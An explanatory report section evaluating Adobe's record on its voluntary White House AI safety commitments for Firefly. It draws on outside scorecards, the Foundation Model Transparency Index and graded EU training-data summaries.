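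The article includes no results that an outsider could check. Adobe doesn't give the share of prompts that produced harmful images, before or after the changes, and illustrates its progress on diversity with grids of pictures. It interviewed creative people from marginalised communities, but the article doesn't mention testing by independent experts, which commitment 1 requires alongside internal tests. In slides for a talk, Adobe (2024) compared two image models for bias by gender and age, but identified them only as "Image Model A" and "Image Model B", so the comparison can't count as a report on Firefly.

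Adobe described its review procedure to business customers in a 2024 brochure, *Generative AI Built for Business*. A product team first fills in an assessment of what could go wrong. If the company's AI Ethics Review Board judges the risk low, the team goes ahead. If the risk is high, the team works with ethics staff to add data, build filters or retrain the model. The board "may conduct a final review" before a feature reaches beta testing, which leaves open how often it does. The security team uses red-teaming and hires outside firms for penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a system.

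This is a reasonable description of a process, and it partly meets the promise in commitment 1 to publish red-teaming procedures. In the brochure, Adobe wrote that it publishes the final results of its security tests in reports on each product. But in a March 2025 fact sheet on Firefly for business customers, Adobe (2025) said that readers of the annual Firefly report must first sign a non-disclosure agreement. A large customer can therefore ask for the report, but journalists and researchers can't quote from it. The fact sheet also repeats that Adobe tests rigorously for bias and harm, again without giving results.

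For the Firefly models of 2025 and 2026, the search found no public red-team results, safety evaluations or bias measurements. Adobe's index of AI documents lists only the security fact sheets and summaries of training content for Firefly Image 5 and Video 2. Adobe published 38 posts on its security blog between June 2023 and June 2026. Several describe the red team that attacks Adobe's corporate systems to find weaknesses, but none has a title announcing a safety test of Firefly. Adobe's current page for business customers describes "measuring and documenting when harm occurs" as part of responsible development, but doesn't include the measurements.

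Going by the public record, Adobe has therefore largely not met commitment 6, unless it considers none of its later models significant or more powerful than the one it had in September 2023. That position would be odd, because Adobe advertises each new generator as better than the last.

### Model weights

Adobe has published very little about Commitment 3, which concerns the security of unreleased weights. Business customers can train a custom version of Firefly on their own images. Adobe stores what the model learns from those images as "delta weights", numbers that it combines with the base model whenever the customer generates something. Adobe says customers can manage the encryption key for these weights themselves. Its fact sheet on Firefly Services, its tools for developers, also describes encrypted storage for delta weights.

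Both measures protect the customer's additions. The base model is far more valuable to a thief, but the search found no description of who at Adobe can access its weights or how the company would detect a theft by an insider. The March 2025 fact sheet covers the encryption of prompts and images in detail but doesn't mention the weights. Commitment 3 doesn't require a public report, and a company has good reason not to publish details of its defences. Still, outsiders have almost no evidence for judging whether Adobe has kept this commitment.

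The same fact sheet has more detail on commitment 5. In it, Adobe says it saves a copy of the Content Credential whenever a business user downloads an image from the Firefly website, and keeps the image's hash indefinitely. At least for those customers, this is firmer than the phrase "may be stored" on Adobe's April 2026 help page.

### The 2024 pledges on image-based sexual abuse

In September 2024, a year after the original signing, Adobe made further voluntary pledges to the White House about child sexual abuse material and sexual images of adults created or shared without consent. Adobe, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere and Common Crawl agreed to source their training data responsibly and safeguard it from such material, according to Engadget's *White House gets voluntary commitments from AI companies to curb deepfake porn*. All except Common Crawl, a non-profit that collects web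 pages, also promised to test repeatedly during development whether their models could produce such material, and to remove nude images from training data "when appropriate".

The pledges went further than commitment 1, which doesn't mention either kind of image, but they created no penalty for companies that ignored them. Adobe could meet the first pledge more easily than most companies because it trains Firefly on its own stock library, licensed work and material whose copyright has expired, so it doesn't need to collect pictures from across the web. For the stress tests, it could point to its earlier work on Firefly, including blocking words that sexualise children. But Adobe's index of AI documents contains no report on these pledges either, and the search found no figures on how many images were removed from the training data or how often the filters fail.

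Adobe's promise is harder to judge for the partner models in Firefly. Adobe can't clean the training data of a model that another company built, and Google, whose models Adobe now offers in Firefly, didn't join the pledges. In its 2024 brochure, Adobe wrote that it "may build additional processes and filters" for partner models to check what users type and what the model returns. If a user asks a partner model for a sexual image of a real person, protection depends mainly on those filters and the partner's own safeguards. Adobe hasn't published how well its filters work.

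## How outside researchers scored Adobe

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), four researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford, gave Adobe 11 out of 30 points, or 36.7%, on the eight commitments. Adobe has never published a score for itself. The average for all 16 signers, including Apple, which joined in July 2024, was 53.3%. The second cohort, the eight companies that signed in September 2023, averaged 44.6%.

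The paper's text gives Palantir and Scale AI the same score as Adobe, but its table of individual scores lists them at 46.7% and 40%. The published averages match the table, so the mistake is probably in the text. In the table, Adobe and Stability AI tie for last in their cohort at 36.7%. Inflection, from the July 2023 group, has the same score, and only Apple scored lower, at 13.3%.

### How the researchers awarded points

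The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each a yes-or-no test based on a phrase from the signed text. They gave a company a point for each indicator that its own public documents showed it had met. They ignored journalism, leaks, outside analysis and anything published after 31 December 2024. They collected each company's reports, policies and blog posts by hand, then ran a query for every pairing of company and indicator through Perplexity, an AI search engine, and read the pages it linked to. For indicators about a particular model, they scored the company's flagship, which for Adobe was Firefly Image 3.

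Two researchers separately scored every company. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the other 117 by discussion. The paper calls this substantial agreement and attributes many of the disputes to vague commitments and uneven documentation. But two people who each say yes about half the time will agree on about half their answers by chance. The disputes average about seven per company, which is a lot for a company with only 11 points.

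### Where Adobe gained and lost points

| Commitment | Adobe | Average of 16 companies |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | 0 of 3 | 35% |
| 2. Information sharing | 1 of 4 | 53% |
| 3. Security of model weights | 0 of 3 | 23% |
| 4. Third-party reporting of flaws | 1 of 2 | 34% |
| 5. Provenance and watermarking | 4 of 4 | 92% |
| 6. Public reporting | 3 of 7 | 64% |
| 7. Research on societal risks | 1 of 4 | 55% |
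| 8. Society's greatest challenges | 1 of 3 | 35% |
| Total | 11 of 30 (36.7%) | 53.3% |

Adobe earned some of its points for things that nearly every signer had done. All 16 companies got a point for joining the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group that the American standards agency NIST set up. All 16 also got one for describing what their models can do, and all but Apple got one for listing prohibited uses. Outside provenance, Adobe's four remaining points came from:

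- a public list of Firefly's known limitations
- the inclusion of Firefly in its bug bounty
- its use of matching software to detect known child abuse images
- a programme to teach 30 million learners AI literacy and other digital skills by 2030.

The zero for internal red-teaming is the most debatable score, because the researchers accepted that Adobe red-teams Firefly. They withheld the point because it was unclear which risks Adobe tested for, and their criterion required testing for at least misuse, societal risks and national security risks. Adobe's article on bias in Firefly, which the researchers don't mention in their reasons, describes tests for misuse and stereotypes but not for national security risks, so it probably wouldn't have earned the point either.

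Adobe got no point for external red-teaming because the researchers didn't count a bug bounty as an organised exercise by independent experts. That is a fair reading of the text, but the researchers gave the point to Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI for taking part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, a single public event in 2023. The commitment describes a "multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed" regime, and one event hardly meets that description.

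The scoring of commitment 4 was too harsh. The researchers gave one point for setting up new bounties and another for adding AI systems to an existing programme, although the commitment requires only one of the two. Adobe did the second and got half marks.

Commitment 7 has a similar problem. Its headline includes research on "avoiding harmful bias and discrimination", but none of its four indicators covers research on bias. The researchers acknowledged Adobe's work on fairness but gave Adobe no point for it because they didn't consider it safety research. This matters more for Adobe than for most signers, since bias is one of the main risks of an image generator.

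The researchers also gave Palantir a point for reporting appropriate uses because the company describes what its platform is for. Adobe's marketing does much the same for Firefly, but Adobe didn't get the point. With that point, the second bounty point and the one for safety research, Adobe would have 14 of 30 points, or 46.7%. That is still below the overall average, and the same leniency would raise several other companies' scores.

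### What the full marks for provenance are worth

More than a third of Adobe's points came from provenance. Without it, Adobe has 7 of 26 points, or 26.9%, the lowest score in the second cohort.

That calculation is hard on Adobe, though, because Adobe earned its provenance points with working products. Eight of the 16 companies, six of them in the second cohort, got all four provenance points because their flagship models don't generate audio or images. Palantir also got all three points for the security of model weights, on the grounds that it doesn't develop frontier models.

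Leaving out indicators that don't apply to a company would be fairer than awarding the points automatically. Adobe would then stay at 36.7%, while Cohere would fall to 34.6%, Scale AI to 30.8% and Palantir to 30.4%. Adobe would move from joint last in its cohort to joint fourth, behind IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce. Its low rank therefore depends partly on how the researchers scored companies that had nothing to label.

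The evidence for Adobe's audio point is weak. The researchers awarded it for Adobe's web app for signing creators' own files, although their criterion covers audio that a company's AI models create. Adobe would probably have got the point anyway, because Firefly Image 3 makes no sound. The researchers gave Amazon its audio point because it had no audio output to label.

The point for images is better supported, because Firefly attaches Content Credentials to its output. The other two points are for the Verify tool and Adobe's role in founding the CAI. But the researchers asked only whether a company had developed and implemented a labelling system. They didn't test whether the label survives an upload or whether Verify can recognise a file that has lost its metadata, so full marks for "robust" provenance don't show that Firefly's labels are robust.

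### Objections to the scoring

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so Adobe may still have acted. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only commitment 6 requires companies to publish anything substantial about their models. But they argue that it is reasonable to judge the companies by what they disclose, because the companies made their promises in public and had spoken in favour of transparency. They add that using only the companies' own documents is fairer, because each company then controls its score.

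This reply is more convincing for some commitments than for others. Failing to publish breaches commitment 6, so Adobe's score of 3 out of 7 is strong evidence that it fell short. The researchers found no safety evaluations, no results from adversarial testing and nothing specific on societal risks beyond deepfakes. Adobe's zero on commitment 3 shows very little, and the researchers accept that publishing too much detail could weaken security. But they point out that Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each disclosed enough to earn two of the three points, so Adobe could probably disclose more without much risk.

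Some of the criteria are also a poor fit for an image generator. To earn the point for covering all the listed risks, a company had to test for biological weapons and self-replication, among other things, and only OpenAI and Anthropic did. The researchers quoted the list without the September text's qualification that testers need to consider these risks only where relevant. They were similarly strict about safety evaluations and denied IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia the point because their published results didn't cover weapons risks. Even under a looser standard, Adobe would need to show that it had tested for the risks that apply to Firefly, such as sexual images of real people.

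The evidence is also two years old. Adobe has since raised its rewards for reporting AI flaws, which might earn it the second bounty point. Better labels wouldn't raise its provenance score, which was already perfect. Most of the zeros would probably remain, because Adobe still doesn't seem to have published the missing test results.

The researchers share some of these concerns and recommend three changes to future commitments. First, governments should word each promise precisely and specify what evidence would show that a company had kept it. Second, they should tailor promises to particular companies or to their roles in the AI supply chain, instead of giving an image-software company and a chatbot developer the same list. The 2024 White House pledges on image-based sexual abuse already give different companies different duties. Third, governments should require public proof, such as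 a report, six months after signing, of what the company did under each commitment.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which inspired the method of the White House study, does not include a score for Adobe, so it cannot provide a second opinion on the company. The index scores AI developers on 100 indicators of openness about matters such as training data, computing power, risks and use.

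*The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2024) scored 14 developers in May 2024, but not Adobe. Adobe wasn't among the 19 developers the team approached, so its absence doesn't mean that it refused to take part. The December 2025 edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), also left Adobe out. It scored 13 other companies, and the average was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 the year before.

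The index includes companies that specialise in images or video. The 2024 edition assessed Stability AI on a video model. The 2025 edition gave the image company Midjourney 14 out of 100, the joint lowest score, and gave IBM, which is in Adobe's cohort, 95.

The 2024 edition also had developers submit their own reports and let them contest their scores before publication, a safeguard that the White House study doesn't describe. The two scorers initially agreed on 85.3% of the scores, about ten percentage points more than in the White House study. A similar exchange with Adobe might have settled which risks its red team covers.

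### The summary of Firefly's training data

A more recent outside assessment concerns the summary of training content that the EU's AI Act requires companies to publish for their general-purpose AI models. The summary must follow an official template and, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, should help copyright holders and others exercise their legal rights. None of the eight White House commitments covers this information, so a good summary doesn't make up for missing safety results.

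Researchers at the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin evaluated Adobe's summary on 22 July 2026. *Adobe Firefly* (2026) gives it 71.79% for transparency, a C+, and 82.38% for usefulness, a B+.

These percentages measure the quality of the document, not the share of Firefly's training data that Adobe has disclosed. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) present the method in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (GPAI is short for general-purpose AI). According to the AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology*, evaluators work through up to 242 questions, each weighted from 1 to 25, and divide the points a summary earns by the maximum possible. Transparency covers whether the summary's answers are clear, complete, consistent and correct, while usefulness covers whether people can find and understand them. The evaluators generally assume an answer is correct unless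 the document contradicts itself, so Adobe's 98.77% for correctness isn't the result of an audit.

The evaluators appear to have graded Adobe's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) for Firefly Image Model 5. Adobe reported training the model on more than 1 billion images and at least 10,000 hours of video. It named one large public dataset, OpenImages v7. It said it had not used crawlers, which collect web pages automatically, but had searched sites such as Flickr for pictures in the public domain or under an equivalent licence. Adobe also described scanning its visual training content for child sexual abuse material, but gave no figures. The scanning is relevant to its 2024 pledges to the White House.

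Adobe scored worst on private data, with 16.52% for transparency. It said it had obtained private image and video datasets from third parties, but it left out the template's field for describing them. The evaluators gave its section on synthetic data zero for comprehension. In that section, Adobe listed Firefly Image Model 5 and an unnamed "Internal Adobe model" as sources of training images for Firefly Image Model 5, and explained neither entry.

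Adobe still did better than most. In August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) put typical grades at about C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. By December, the lab had graded 64 summaries. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* includes these grades for Adobe and other companies that make image generators:

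| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Bria AI's FIBO | B+ | A+ |
| Adobe Firefly | C+ | B+ |
| Black Forest Labs' FLUX.3 | B | C |
| Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.6 | C+ | C |
| OpenAI's GPT Images 2.0 | C+ | D+ |
| Midjourney's image and video models | D | D+ |

Adobe's advantage over OpenAI and Microsoft is therefore in usefulness, since all three have the same grade for transparency.

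Adobe fixed the main fault in its next summary, *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Firefly Video Model 2 and is dated August. The summary describes Adobe's private datasets as licensed images and video of people, products and environments, but doesn't name the suppliers. It also contains a new contradiction, because Adobe answered "No" when asked whether it had used publicly available datasets but elsewhere lists publicly available images under Creative Commons licences. The lab's December list has no grade for this summary.
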